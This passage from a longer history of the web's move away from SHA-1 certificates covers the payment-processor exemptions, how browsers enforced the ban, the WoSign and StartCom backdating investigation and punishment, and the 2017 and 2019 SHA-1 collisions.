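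On 13 October Mozilla approved new certificates, but only until 31 December. Coclin asked for the same February date that TSYS had received, and First Data said New Year was a terrible time for payments to fail because of gift returns, holiday sales and sporting events. Markham answered that First Data could switch to SHA-2 on any earlier day. In the reply that Coclin quoted, Markham said he had to choose between the policy and the TSYS precedent, and had chosen the policy because of the moral hazard. Google took the same position.

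Changing the expiry date meant preparing and testing the certificates again, with little time left. Coclin therefore suggested that Symantec issue them with the March date and revoke them at the end of December. Sleevi (2016) refused in *SHA-1 exception request*, writing that revocation protected only some users and did nothing about moral hazard. He blamed the TSYS date on a mistake by Symantec that nobody had caught. Markham later called it an oversight too.

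Coclin disputed this, and he had the better argument. When TSYS applied, Ayer had pointed out publicly that the February date broke the procedure's limit. The browser makers may have overlooked his message, but nobody had hidden the date from them. Google and Mozilla could reasonably decide not to repeat the exception, but First Data had good reason to feel it was getting worse treatment than a competitor.

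First Data got certificates that expired on 31 December. Lamb had predicted that it would ask for more time, and on 13 December it requested an extension to February. *Posted on behalf of customer* (Sleevi, 2016) quotes the request, in which the company estimated that about 10% of merchants on the affected systems would be unable to take payments. Coclin added on First Data's behalf that the company had now also used a withdrawn root, with limited success.

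Rich Salz of the content delivery company Akamai thought browser makers should agree. He saw no additional cryptographic danger in a few carefully controlled certificates, and wrote that a refusal would look like "petulance and bullying". Salz was probably right about the danger, since the procedure had made an attack very difficult. But Markham objected mainly on grounds of fairness. He wrote in *Posted on behalf of customer* (2016) that processors that had done the work on time would learn from another extension that they could have just asked for more time. He also doubted that merchants who had ignored months of warnings would all upgrade by February.

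Lamb had meanwhile found evidence against First Data's claim that software makers could test their products with SHA-256 from November 2014. The company's own notice to them gave the date as March 2016, and the earliest SHA-256 certificate Lamb could find for the test server was from June 2016. If he was right, some of the suppliers First Data blamed for moving slowly had only a few months to prepare.

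On 20 December, Markham announced that Mozilla had reconsidered its decision and would not change it. *Industry Mandated SHA/TLS Updates*, a notice from the payment software company Datacap, listed First Data's upgrade deadline as 28 December and TSYS's as 17 January.

### Did the exemptions weaken the deadline?

Ayer's prediction came partly true. Symantec and First Data used the February date for TSYS as an argument in October and again in December, and Google and Mozilla had to spend weeks explaining why they would not repeat it. Allowing that date was the clearest mistake in the exemptions because, although it added little danger, it gave the next applicant reason to think the limit was negotiable.

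Still, the exemptions did much less damage than Ballot 152 would have. The ballot would have let every authority sell SHA-1 certificates to any customer for another year. Under the exemptions, Worldpay got seven certificates and TSYS got about the same number. The browser makers became stricter over time. Worldpay got its answer in a day, but TSYS had to wait ten days and answer awkward questions in public, and First Data failed to get a second extension.

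Pressing merchants to upgrade also seems to have worked better than giving them more time at the start would have, judging by First Data's figures. The share of merchants who weren't ready fell from about 25% in September to about 10% in December, although some of the improvement may have come from better counting. If Google and Mozilla had agreed to March at the outset, many of those merchants would probably have waited until after the holidays. If they had refused any extension, all the merchants who weren't ready in late October would have lost card payments at once. The two extra months made the deadline easier to meet without changing the date on which browsers would refuse SHA-1.

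The companies that got the most time never applied for an exemption. First Data complained in December that some processors would be using SHA-1 until May 2017. Markham replied that if those processors had bought their certificates before 2015, they deserved congratulations for their foresight. Their terminals could keep using SHA-1 for months after First Data's had to stop, and the processors didn't have to publish their plans, explain themselves or submit to a collision test.

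## How was the ban enforced against websites and certificate authorities?

The Forum's ban on new SHA-1 certificates began on 1 January 2016, and Firefox 43 started to enforce it the same day. The browser showed an "Untrusted Connection" error for any SHA-1 certificate with a 2016 start date, as Mozilla's *Continuing to Phase Out SHA-1 Certificates* had announced. Hardly any public website had such a certificate yet, so most people noticed nothing, but some Firefox users could not open any secure site.

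### Firefox's false start

Antivirus programs or security equipment inspected these users' encrypted traffic. Such a product intercepts the connection and gives the browser a substitute certificate, created on the spot for the site. The browser accepts the substitute because the antivirus program or a company's IT department has added the product's root certificate to the computer. Some products still signed their substitutes with SHA-1, and Firefox rejected these because they had 2016 dates.

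Firefox also downloaded its updates over HTTPS, so Mozilla couldn't send these users a fix through its usual updates. Mozilla's *Man-in-the-Middle Interfering with Increased Security* (2016), published on 6 January, advised them to change a hidden setting or use another browser to download the latest version, which accepted new SHA-1 certificates again. But a developer of Tor Browser, a privacy browser built on Firefox, wanted to keep the block (gk, in *Make sure certificates signed with SHA-1 are not accepted anymore in ESR*).

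Mozilla's block had been too broad. The Forum's ban applied only to public certificate authorities, but Firefox had blocked new SHA-1 certificates from every issuer, including private devices that the ban didn't cover. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, Firefox 48 restored the block on 1 August 2016 for publicly trusted authorities only. For the almost seven months that the block was off, Firefox accepted new SHA-1 certificates from any issuer it trusted, and Mozilla could enforce the ban only by threatening to punish authorities that broke it.

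### Should private roots be exempt?

On 18 January, Richard Barnes of Mozilla asked whether Firefox should use a narrower block that let privately installed roots use SHA-1 for "some more time". He raised the idea in *Update to phasing out SHA-1 Certs* (Wilson, 2015), a mailing list discussion that his colleague Kathleen Wilson had started.

Eric Mill thought Mozilla should grant an exemption only if it had no other way to get rid of SHA-1 on the public web. He argued that an exemption would remove all pressure on companies and their suppliers to fix their equipment. He wanted browser makers to act together, because a company whose equipment stopped working with one browser would tell its staff to use another. Barnes replied that companies were also quite willing to keep using old browsers, which would be worse for security.

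Ryan Sleevi of Google defended the exemption. A forger who exploited one company's private authority could deceive only computers that trusted it, but one who exploited a public authority could deceive every Firefox user. Sleevi also doubted that error messages would put pressure on the right people. An employee who sees an error can't repair the company's security scanner, and is more likely to switch browsers or learn to ignore warnings. He expected companies to demand a setting to turn SHA-1 back on anyway. If that setting covered public certificates too, it would encourage public authorities to break the ban.

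Jakob Bohm, who ran IT at a software company, suggested another test, under which Firefox would accept SHA-1 certificates only from roots that were themselves signed with SHA-1. This would have broken devices Sleevi had seen that had a SHA-2 root but signed their substitute certificates with SHA-1. The test would also have been hard to explain to users, since some public roots existed in several versions with different hash functions.

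Sleevi was right that the danger was far smaller for private roots, but Mill's worry about lost pressure was also reasonable. Google's eventual policy met both concerns fairly well. Whalley (2016), in *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, announced that from March 2017 Chrome would refuse SHA-1 certificates from private roots unless a company set a policy to allow them. Even then the page would lose its padlock, and Google would remove the option in the first version released after 1 January 2019. Firefox accepted such certificates by default, with no end date, and Microsoft's browsers did not restrict them.

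### Mozilla tests before it blocks

Mozilla still had to block the SHA-1 certificates that public authorities had issued before 2016. The exemption protected users of ordinary antivirus programs and company scanners, but Mozilla worried that a public authority might have given somebody a SHA-1 certificate for intercepting traffic. If so, anyone whose traffic was being intercepted with it would lose access to all secure sites, and to Firefox updates, when the block began. The Forum's rules forbade such certificates, but nobody knew whether any existed.

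As an experiment in December 2016, Mozilla sent Firefox users a small add-on that connected to a Mozilla website and examined the certificate it received. If the certificate was not the expected one, the add-on checked whether it used SHA-1 and led to a publicly trusted root. In all 2,822,178 successful connections, the certificate led to the genuine root. In 26 other cases the browser received a certificate from a different root, but these certificates were for the wrong site and Firefox had already rejected them. There were hundreds of other errors, which looked ordinary. Mozilla concluded that it could block public SHA-1 certificates without cutting anyone off from updates.

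Mozilla then turned on the block for a growing share of users, first in test versions and then in the ordinary release. The add-on repeated the probe on each computer before changing the setting, so a user behind an undiscovered interception device would keep the old setting. The rollout finished on schedule with Firefox 52 in March 2017. This method was much better than the one used in January 2016, when Mozilla changed the rule for everybody on one day without knowing how common the devices were.

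By then, enforcing the ban would also break far fewer connections. Barnes had reported in November 2015 that about 10% of Firefox's certificate checks still involved SHA-1. Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) put SHA-1's share of use at 3.5% in May 2016 and 0.8% that October, and it had fallen to 0.09% of connections in Firefox 50 by the time of the rollout. These measures may not be exactly comparable, but the fall is too large for that to matter. Internet scans still found about 300,000 machines with publicly trusted SHA-1 certificates, but Mozilla's staff found that many were payment systems that no browser would visit.

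### Chrome and Microsoft finish the job

Google removed SHA-1 support in Chrome 56, which reached ordinary users in late January 2017. Visitors to a site that still used a public SHA-1 certificate then saw a full-page warning. Google tied the change to a Chrome version rather than a calendar date so that it would go through the test versions first.

Microsoft was the first of the three browser makers to set a deadline and the last to enforce it. After the freestart collision of October 2015, Microsoft considered moving its block up to June 2016, and Mozilla considered July. Rick Andrews of Symantec objected that large companies had been counting on all of 2016 to finish the work, and asked the browser makers to at least agree on one date. Neither company adopted the earlier date it had considered.

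Instead, Microsoft moved its deadline back to 14 February 2017. Jody Cloutier of Microsoft explained in an April 2016 message that companies freeze their systems over the holidays, so a January deadline was "effectively a November date" (quoted in Stradling, 2016, *Microsoft Adjusts the SHA-1 Deprecation Date*). SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Plans Valentine's Breakup With SHA-1* still reported the February date in November 2016, but the block came on 9 May 2017. The holidays can't explain those last three months of delay, and Microsoft's *Windows Enforcement of SHA1 Certificates* attributes the company's changes of plan only to "extensive consultations" with the industry.

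Microsoft's browsers stopped showing a padlock for SHA-1 sites in the summer of 2016, according to Oot and Stephens (2016). But the block covered only Edge and Internet Explorer 11. Older versions of Internet Explorer, and other companies' programs that relied on Windows to check certificates, still accepted SHA-1 by default.

| Browser | Blocked public SHA-1 certificates | SHA-1 under private roots |
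|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Version 56, late January 2017 | Blocked from version 57, unless a company opted out |
| Firefox | Gradually, finishing with version 52 in March 2017 | Accepted by default |
| Edge and Internet Explorer 11 | 9 May 2017 | Accepted |

Throughout 2016, a certificate authority could still sell a SHA-1 certificate that worked in the main browsers if it backdated the certificate to 2015.

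### Sixty-two certificates from one Sunday

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, backdated SHA-1 certificates. The first clue came from Computest, a Dutch security company that was testing StartEncrypt, the Israeli authority StartCom's automated service. By changing a number in the request, a tester could make the service issue certificates from WoSign instead. Two of those certificates used SHA-1 and had a start date of 20 December 2015, although the tester had ordered them in June 2016. Christiaan Ottow reported this on Mozilla's mailing list on 1 July, as Wilson recorded in *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date on SSL*.

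On 17 August, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. Google and Mozilla began a public investigation, and volunteers searched the archives of issued certificates for other irregularities. Thijs Alkemade of Computest did much of the work on the SHA-1 certificates.

WoSign had used one template for many of its SHA-1 certificates since May 2015. These certificates were easy to find because they all expired at the same moment, at the end of 29 December 2016, China time. The investigators found 939. Nearly all had start dates on Chinese working days, so an employee had probably approved each one by hand. Of those with weekend dates, 13 were from Saturdays, four were from a Sunday that was officially a working day, and 62 were from Sunday, 20 December 2015.

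The times of day were also unusual. Most certificates from this template started during office hours, and Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* notes that a lunch break is visible. But the start times of the 62 Sunday certificates were spread over all 24 hours. Either WoSign's staff had worked around the clock that Sunday and approved a record number of certificates, or a program had replaced the real date with 20 December and left the time unchanged.

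### What the log timestamps proved

Six of the 62 certificates contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs. An authority has to get such a timestamp before it signs the final certificate, so it can't have signed the certificate before the time shown, whatever start date it wrote.

A timestamp shows only the earliest time a certificate could have been signed. Three of the six certificates had timestamps from 4, 5 and 18 January 2016, which proved that WoSign had signed them with SHA-1 after the ban began. The other three had timestamps from 31 December 2015, which proved that the start date was false, but WoSign could have signed them later that day, when SHA-1 was still allowed.

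A false start date can have an innocent explanation, so Mozilla compared the six certificates with WoSign's normal practice. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this kind with embedded timestamps, and the gap between start date and timestamp was usually less than three hours. It was 10 to 28 days for the six and never more than 51 hours for the others.

Even this proof existed only because the six were "extended validation" certificates, a more expensive type for which Chrome displayed the company's name, but only if they contained log timestamps. WoSign's cheaper certificates didn't need timestamps, and most of the 62 had none. For those, the investigators had to rely on the Sunday pattern and on the customers' other certificates. Many of the sites had also received a SHA-256 certificate in 2016, perhaps in the same order. One site's SHA-1 and SHA-256 certificates both had timestamps,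 which were 17 seconds apart. Alkemade (2016) admitted that he had no cryptographic evidence against the certificates without timestamps, and feared that none could exist.

WoSign (2016) replied on 16 September with a report on 64 suspicious certificates. It admitted that it should not have issued eight of them: the two from the StartEncrypt test and the six with timestamps. It called the other 56 normal orders from 2015. WoSign said that for each of the six timestamped certificates, its system had signed a SHA-1 version in 2015 before the order stalled over payment or documents. When the order went ahead in January, the system correctly produced a SHA-256 version, but a bug sent both to the log.

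A bug of this kind might explain why WoSign sent the SHA-1 versions to a log, but a certificate signed in 2015 could not contain a timestamp from January 2016. WoSign's system must have signed with SHA-1 again after the ban, even if nobody intended it. The bug also did not explain why all 62 certificates were dated the same Sunday. According to PKI Consortium (2016), a trade body of certificate authorities, WoSign later admitted in a published report that it had backdated all 64.

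### Tyro and the hidden owner

The investigators found the most telling example at StartCom. Tyro, an Australian payment processor, had a SHA-1 certificate from GeoTrust, a Symantec brand, that expired on 7 June 2016. GeoTrust had supplied a SHA-256 replacement in May, but on 8 June a public log showed a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro from StartCom, which had not supplied Tyro before. The certificate's start date was 20 December 2015.

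For that date to be true, Tyro must have ordered from a new supplier just before Christmas, six months before it needed the certificate. StartCom must have issued it by hand while its website was closed for an upgrade, and Tyro must have left it unused until its old one ran out. Mozilla thought it more likely that Tyro had discovered in May or June that it still needed a SHA-1 certificate, and that StartCom had backdated one so that neither company had to ask for an exception. Tyro's competitor TSYS was about to spend weeks answering public questions to get such an exception.

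The Tyro certificate also linked StartCom to WoSign. Its serial number followed a pattern found in WoSign's certificates. WoSign's serial numbers were 128 bits long and, for no obvious reason, always began with a hexadecimal digit from 1 to 6. When Mozilla asked how WoSign generated the numbers, WoSign sent code that did not produce the pattern. StartCom's numbers had begun to follow it in December 2015. At the same time, StartCom's quiet days had moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

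Company records showed that WoSign had acquired all of StartCom on 1 November 2015 through a British company, which it owned through a Hong Kong company. Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive, was a director of each company in the chain. Buying another authority was legal, but Mozilla's rules required authorities to report a change of ownership, and nobody had reported this one.

When Mozilla asked about it in February 2016, Wang wrote that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed. Eddy Nigg of StartCom said his company had a "long-standing business relationship" with WoSign. In September, Wang still called them two independent companies. Markham (2016), in *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom*, reported that StartCom had also threatened a former employee with legal action for trying to publicise the matter. The two companies had each voted on seven Forum ballots, although the bylaws allowed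 only one vote for companies under common control. Their votes had never decided the result.

WoSign owned StartCom and could have carried on business under StartCom's name if Mozilla had punished only WoSign, so Mozilla decided to treat the two companies as one.

### The punishment

*Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (Wilson, 2016), published on 13 October 2016, concluded that WoSign had deliberately evaded the rules to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates, and had continued the deception after Mozilla asked about it directly. WoSign had suggested that Mozilla restrict it to customers in China, but Mozilla's investigators answered that users in China deserved trustworthy authorities as much as anyone else.

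Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced the final decision on 24 October. Firefox 51 would reject any certificate that either authority issued with a start date after 21 October. Mozilla also blocked the known backdated certificates and said it would eventually remove both authorities' roots. It stopped accepting audits from the Hong Kong branch of Ernst & Young, which had missed several of WoSign's problems.

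Mozilla left older certificates alone to spare the websites that used them. This meant relying on start dates written by an authority that it had just caught falsifying them. Sleevi had warned in 2014 that browsers could not trust these dates, and Mozilla admitted the weakness. To deter more backdating, it threatened to remove all the companies' roots immediately if anyone found another backdated certificate. The threat was probably enough, because so many people were now watching WoSign.

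Google's solution was technically stronger. In *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, Whalley (2016) announced that Chrome 56 would also reject certificates issued after 21 October. It would accept older ones only if they met Google's Certificate Transparency requirements or belonged to certain domains known to be customers. Google planned to shorten the list of domains in later versions until Chrome trusted no certificates from either company. Apple had already made a similar decision, with a cut-off date of 19 September according to a participant in Mozilla's discussion.

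Some innocent sites suffered anyway. Google acknowledged that it could not keep trusting every existing certificate and still protect users. Ristic (2017) reported that many sites with WoSign and StartCom certificates began to have problems when the changes took effect in January.

WoSign had also let applicants add domains they didn't control to an order after the checks were complete, and when it discovered one case, it did not look properly for others. Mozilla called the backdating the most serious failure, but in its announcement it justified the punishment by the companies' "levels of deception". An authority that had backdated 60 certificates but admitted it on the first day might well have remained trusted.

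### Milder cases

Other authorities that signed with SHA-1 after the deadline received little punishment. Symantec's staff mistakenly signed eight certificates for TSYS, more than log timestamps could prove WoSign had signed after the deadline, but Symantec had dated them correctly and was already asking publicly for permission. Its size may also have helped, though it had not stopped browser makers from penalising Symantec in late 2015 for issuing improper test certificates.

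Microsoft broke its own root program's ban on new SHA-1 certificates. In April 2016, Rob Stradling of Comodo pointed out that one of Microsoft's certificate authorities had issued three of them in March, valid until June 2017. He suspected that Windows Update would fail when Windows stopped accepting them.

Between January and March 2015, WoSign had issued 1,132 SHA-1 certificates that would still be valid in 2017. It had broken no rule and escaped punishment, because the Forum's Ballot 118 said only that authorities "SHOULD NOT" do this. WoSign reported the certificates to its auditor and promised to revoke the remaining ones by the end of 2016.

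### The gap in Mozilla's rules

In November 2016, ten months after the ban took effect, Mozilla noticed that its own policy did not ban SHA-1. Markham (2016), in *Implementing a SHA-1 ban via Mozilla policy*, explained that Mozilla had just required certificate authorities to follow the Baseline Requirements, which covered website certificates. Mozilla's policy still accepted SHA-1 until a practical attack was "imminent", and Mozilla had never told authorities that one was.

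An authority could therefore keep signing email certificates with SHA-1 under a root that browsers trusted. GlobalSign had created new subordinate authorities for this earlier in 2016. GlobalSign's Doug Beattie said some customers still needed SHA-1 for email or for identifying users, including the US Food and Drug Administration and the Belgian and Peruvian governments. GlobalSign had told Mozilla about the new authorities in March and saw nothing in the rules against them.

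This endangered websites because a forger could use a collision to copy the signature from an email certificate to a certificate for a bank's website. GlobalSign had put no technical limits on its new authorities, so browsers would have accepted website certificates from them.

Nick Lamb, a regular participant in these discussions, suggested limiting each authority that still used SHA-1. Mozilla could require a marking in the authority's own certificate that allowed it to issue only email certificates, or one that prevented it from creating further authorities. He worked out what a forger would gain from one successful collision in each case:

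| Limits on the authority | What the forger gets |
|---|---|
| None | An authority that can sign for any website |
| Email only | An authority that can sign for any email address |
| No further authorities | One certificate, perhaps covering a major website |
| Both | One email certificate |

Lamb wanted to make an attack unprofitable, reasoning that a forger would be unlikely to pay for a collision to impersonate one email user. He also wanted these certificates to have long random serial numbers.

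After Markham turned these ideas into a draft, another expert pointed out that in browsers other than Firefox, a forger could use a special type of certificate to copy the signing authority itself, so the ban on creating further authorities would not stop him. That made the email-only limit more important. But authorities objected to that limit because email certificates often serve a second purpose, such as logging in to a website. Beattie also feared that older programs would reject certificates from an authority with such limits. By 28 November, Markham's latest draft excluded website certificates but offered email users little protection, and he was asking authorities why Mozilla shouldn't ban SHA-1 for email as well.

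This discussion still mattered despite the final browser blocks, because Firefox users could click past the warning and people with older versions would not see one.

### Why authorities feared removal

An authority could lose most of its business if even one major browser maker stopped trusting it. Authorities knew this could happen. Browser makers had removed DigiNotar after the 2011 break-in, and in 2015 Mozilla had stopped trusting new certificates from CNNIC, another Chinese authority. WoSign presumably didn't expect to be caught, because it put its whole business at risk for about 60 certificates, or 0.03% of the roughly 195,000 it said it had issued from the start of 2015 to early July 2016.

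The threat was also credible because browser makers could carry it out without breaking every site that used the authority. They could reject only new certificates, which stops an authority's sales immediately but gives existing customers time to find another supplier. Cooperation between browser makers also helped. Sleevi, who worked for Google, signed Mozilla's report on WoSign, and the two companies chose the same cut-off date.

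This becomes harder as an authority gets bigger. For CNNIC, Mozilla had listed existing customers whose certificates would keep working. Wilson wrote that WoSign and StartCom had issued too many certificates for that, so Mozilla used the certificates' start dates instead. Removing an authority completely can also do damage that nobody foresees. Phillip Hallam-Baker, who had thought it right to remove DigiNotar, later heard at a conference that its removal had shut down the port of Amsterdam and left meat rotting on the quays. Markham replied that somebody had evidently learned a lesson about single points of failure. But the port's only mistake was its choice of supplier, and suddenly removing one of the largest authorities would have harmed far more customers in the same way.

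## Was SHA-1 gone before it could be attacked?

Researchers published the first SHA-1 collision on 23 February 2017, about four weeks after Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities. Firefox had not quite finished its own block, and Microsoft's was still almost eleven weeks away. The delay did no harm, because this collision could not be used to forge a certificate. The first chosen-prefix collision, a kind that can be used for forgery, existed by October 2019, more than two years after all three companies had begun refusing SHA-1 certificates.

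### The collision of 2017

In *The first collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues describe carrying out an improved version of the attack that Marc Stevens published in 2013. The team came from CWI, a Dutch research institute, and Google, which supplied the computers.

The team first searched for two different blocks that left SHA-1's internal state almost the same. It then needed a second pair whose differences would cancel the remaining difference. The team found the first pair using ordinary processors in eight places, and the second, which was harder, using graphics cards. The whole search took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics card time. That is equivalent to $2^{63.1}$ SHA-1 operations, or about $10^{19}$.

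Stevens and colleagues estimated that a patient buyer could have rented the graphics cards for $110,000. That is within the range of $75,000 to $120,000 that the discoverers of the freestart collision had forecast for a full collision in 2015. But the team was lucky, because the second search would take about 2.5 times as long on average, which would have raised the cost of the graphics cards to about $275,000. Jesse Walker's rough forecast from 2012, despite its errors, works out at about $260,000 for early 2017.

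The two colliding files had the same opening $P$ and the same ending $S$:

$$H(P \| M_1 \| M_2 \| S) = H(P \| M_1' \| M_2' \| S)$$

The two PDF files differed only within two blocks in the middle, 128 bytes in all, which the attack filled with random-looking data. Both files contained the same two pictures, and the differing bytes determined which picture a viewer showed.

A certificate has no such switch. A forger could hide the random-looking data in the public key. But the holder's name comes before the key, in the opening that both certificates share, so he would end up with two certificates for a website he already controlled.

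### The chosen-prefix collision

In 2015 the best published method for a chosen-prefix collision needed about $2^{77}$ operations and would have cost billions of dollars. Leurent and Peyrin published a method that needed far fewer operations in 2019 and improved it further before they ran it. The final version needed $2^{63.4}$ operations, about 13,000 times fewer than the 2015 method. This reduction came from better methods, since operation counts don't depend on hardware speed.

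The attack is harder than the one from 2017 because two different openings leave SHA-1 in two different states, and the attacker can't control how those states differ. Leurent and Peyrin first tried many continuations of both openings until they found two whose states differed in a way they knew how to remove. They then added nine pairs of blocks to remove the difference step by step. The 2017 attack needed only two pairs because its files started from the same state.

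For "SHA-1 is a Shambles", Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin rented 900 graphics cards for two months and paid $75,000 to produce a chosen-prefix collision. They had paid high rental prices and lost some time preparing, so they estimated that the attack should cost $45,000, and a plain collision $11,000. In 2015 a chosen-prefix collision took 65,536 times as much work as a plain one, but with their method it took only about four times as much.

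Leurent and Peyrin used the collision for their PGP forgery. The attacker's identity certificate included a photograph because an image file can hold extra data that viewing software ignores. Leurent and Peyrin told the developers of GnuPG, a widely used PGP program, about the collision on 1 October 2019. By the end of November, GnuPG had released a version that rejected recent SHA-1 identity signatures.

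In their view, web certificates were still at risk if an authority both signed with SHA-1 and used predictable serial numbers. Buyers could still get SHA-1 certificates, mainly for old devices. Modern browsers would have rejected a forgery, but other software was less strict. The Windows 10 mail program seemed to accept a mail server's SHA-1 certificate without a warning. So did OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encrypted connections, in the default settings of most Linux distributions.

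### How wide was the margin?

The table compares each step of the retirement with the two attacks. For the chosen-prefix collision it uses 1 October 2019, when Leurent and Peyrin already had their result, although they did not announce it until January 2020.

| Step | Compared with the plain collision | Compared with the chosen-prefix collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new certificates, 1 January 2016 | Almost 14 months early | 3 years 9 months early |
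| Chrome's block, late January 2017 | About 4 weeks early | 2 years 8 months early |
| Firefox's block complete, March 2017 | About 2 weeks late | Almost 2 years 7 months early |
| Microsoft's block, 9 May 2017 | Almost 11 weeks late | Almost 2 years 5 months early |

In 2014, Bruce Morton of Entrust argued that browsers could leave old SHA-1 certificates alone once authorities stopped signing new ones. The last certificates issued under the Forum's rules would have expired in the spring of 2019, a few months before the chosen-prefix collision. If every authority had stopped on time, Morton's plan would probably have been safe.

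Not all certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates. WoSign backdated certificates in 2016, and other authorities were still selling SHA-1 certificates for old devices when Leurent and Peyrin wrote. If browsers had still accepted SHA-1 from every authority, a forger would have needed only one authority that used predictable serial numbers. Modern browsers removed that danger for their users by blocking SHA-1, whatever the authorities did.

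The margin was also partly luck. The freestart collision of 2015 took about $2^{57.5}$ operations and cost roughly $2,000 in rented computing. At the same price per operation, the chosen-prefix method of 2019 would have cost about $120,000 in 2015. So the web was safe that year mainly because nobody was known to have worked out the method. An intelligence agency might have found it earlier in secret, as the makers of the Flame malware had done with MD5.

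No forged SHA-1 web certificate is known. Stevens's software detected Leurent and Peyrin's collision, so it could probably have caught a similar forgery if somebody had tested the certificate. But a forger who attacked only a few people might have avoided such a test. Security researchers discovered Flame's forged signature only after they found the malware in 2012.

### Counting sites and counting visits

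When browsers began to refuse SHA-1, their users rarely encountered it. By October 2016 it accounted for less than 1% of use in Firefox, according to Mozilla. Yet in November Venafi, which sells certificate-management software, reported that 35% of websites still used SHA-1.

| Date | What the figure measures | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Certificates in use, counted by Netcraft | Nearly 1 million |
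| November 2015 | Firefox's certificate checks | About 10% |
| May 2016 | Use in Firefox | 3.5% |
| October 2016 | Use in Firefox | 0.8% |
| November 2016 | Websites, counted by Venafi | 35% |
| Early 2017 | Connections in Firefox 50 | 0.09% |
| Early 2017 | Machines found by internet scans | About 300,000 |

Venafi and Mozilla could both have been right. A count of sites gives a forgotten server the same weight as Facebook, while a count of connections weights each site by its traffic. If the 35% of sites with SHA-1 certificates accounted for 0.8% of connections, the average site with a newer certificate received about 67 times as many connections as the average SHA-1 site. That is plausible, because a few large sites get much of the traffic and have staff to replace their certificates.

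Scans also find machines that no browser visits, such as the payment servers in Mozilla's count. Mozilla said that certificate authorities had already revoked the certificates on about 11% of the 300,000 machines. Venafi also had a commercial reason to publish a large number, since it sold a remedy.

For a browser maker deciding when to refuse SHA-1, the share of connections using it is a better measure than the number of sites, because it shows how many error pages people will see. That share was 0.09%, or about one connection in 1,100. The number of sites is more useful for estimating how many owners still have work to do. Neither measure captures the risk of forgery, since a forger could impersonate a site that had never used SHA-1.

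### Would the web have moved anyway?

MD5 suggests what might have happened without deadlines. Certificate authorities were still signing with it four years after the first collisions in 2004, and Chrome still accepted it more than seven years after them. If SHA-1 had followed the same course after the collision of February 2017, authorities would still have been selling SHA-1 certificates in 2021, more than a year after the chosen-prefix collision, and Chrome would have dropped SHA-1 in mid-2024.

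One earlier case can't prove much, and the industry had changed since then. In 2004 neither the CA/Browser Forum nor the Baseline Requirements existed. By 2014 the industry had seen both the rogue certificate authority and Flame. Even if authorities had kept selling SHA-1 certificates, random serial numbers would have stopped a forger at any authority that used them properly. A slower retirement would have made forgery possible for longer, but a forger would still have had to find a careless authority.

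There is better evidence that customers changed their behaviour before the ban. Netcraft counted nearly one million SHA-1 certificates in October 2015, of which authorities had issued a little over 120,000 that year. If customers had been buying two-year certificates at a steady rate, the number would have been about 400,000, so sales must have fallen sharply while SHA-1 certificates were still allowed.

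Chrome's warnings, which began in November 2014, are an obvious explanation for the move away from SHA-1, but Microsoft's deadline had already had some effect. By Microsoft's figures, SHA-2's share of certificates more than quadrupled in the months after the company announced it, but growth had slowed sharply by the time Google proposed its warnings. The deadline seems to have led willing customers, or the certificate authorities that served them, to switch, while many others stayed on SHA-1.

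Early in 2015, WoSign was still issuing SHA-1 certificates valid into 2017, but from May it sold many that expired just before the end of 2016. Chrome showed a yellow triangle for these, which evidently didn't deter WoSign, and a red X for certificates valid into 2017. WoSign may have chosen the earlier expiry dates to avoid the red X, or because certificates valid into 2017 would stop working in Windows. Its behaviour fits both explanations because Google had tied its most severe warning to the date Microsoft chose for its block.

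The ban alone caused much of the decline from January 2016, because owners could no longer renew a SHA-1 certificate. If every SHA-1 certificate had lasted one year and equal numbers had expired each month, expiry alone would have reduced SHA-1's share in Firefox from 10% to about 6% by mid-May and 2% by mid-October. The measured shares were lower, at 3.5% and 0.8%, and certificates lasting more than a year would make the expected fall even slower.

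Many owners therefore probably replaced their certificates early. But the calculation is rough, because the 10% figure may not measure exactly the same thing as the later ones. Busy sites, which dominate Firefox's figures, may also renew their certificates more often than other sites. And each new site with a SHA-256 certificate reduced SHA-1's share without anybody replacing an old certificate.

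SHA-1 also survived in many systems that browsers did not control. At the end of 2019, Leurent and Peyrin found that about 17% of servers for SSH, which administrators use to log in to machines remotely, still used SHA-1 signatures when setting up a connection. They also found that 18% of top-level domains, such as country domains, used SHA-1 to sign internet address records. In 2017, Stevens and colleagues estimated that up to 10% of credit card payment systems still used SHA-1 certificates.

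This comparison supports the view that the web dropped SHA-1 faster because of browsers, but the other systems had their own reasons for being slow. A forger attacking an SSH connection would have to compute the collision within seconds or minutes, so administrators had less reason to hurry. The Forum's ban did target payment terminals, but somebody often had to update or replace them by hand.

On this evidence, the deadlines and warnings probably brought the change forward by years. It isn't possible to say how much Google's warnings contributed, because Microsoft's block, Chrome's red mark and the Forum's ban all concerned the same few dates, and a site owner who switched in 2015 could have been responding to any of them. Comparing similar sites with and without Chrome's warnings would help, but Chrome showed the warnings to everybody at once.

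### The SHA-1 signatures that remained

After the 2016 ban on new SHA-1 certificates, authorities still used SHA-1 in some of the messages that report revoked certificates. A browser can ask an authority whether a certificate is still good, and the authority signs its answer. By 2022 the rules forbade authorities to use SHA-1 when signing these answers with the same key that signed certificates. Without this rule, a forger might have been able to copy the signature from an answer onto a false certificate.

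Authorities could still use SHA-1 to sign the answers if they used a separate key that could not sign valid website certificates. In January 2022, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC053* set an end date for that too. All 21 authorities that voted supported it, as did four browser makers and the network equipment maker Cisco. Bruce Morton, who had opposed Chrome's warnings in 2014, was one of the ballot's two endorsers.

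Even Google's certificate authority made a new SHA-1 signature after the chosen-prefix collision. Google Trust Services' *Signing SHA-1 Hash for existing CA certificate with changes in Key Usage* explains that the authority replaced a root certificate in August 2020 to fix a compliance problem. It kept SHA-1 to change as little as possible and avoid trouble with existing software. The risk was tiny because Google wrote the whole certificate and browsers don't rely on a root's signature.

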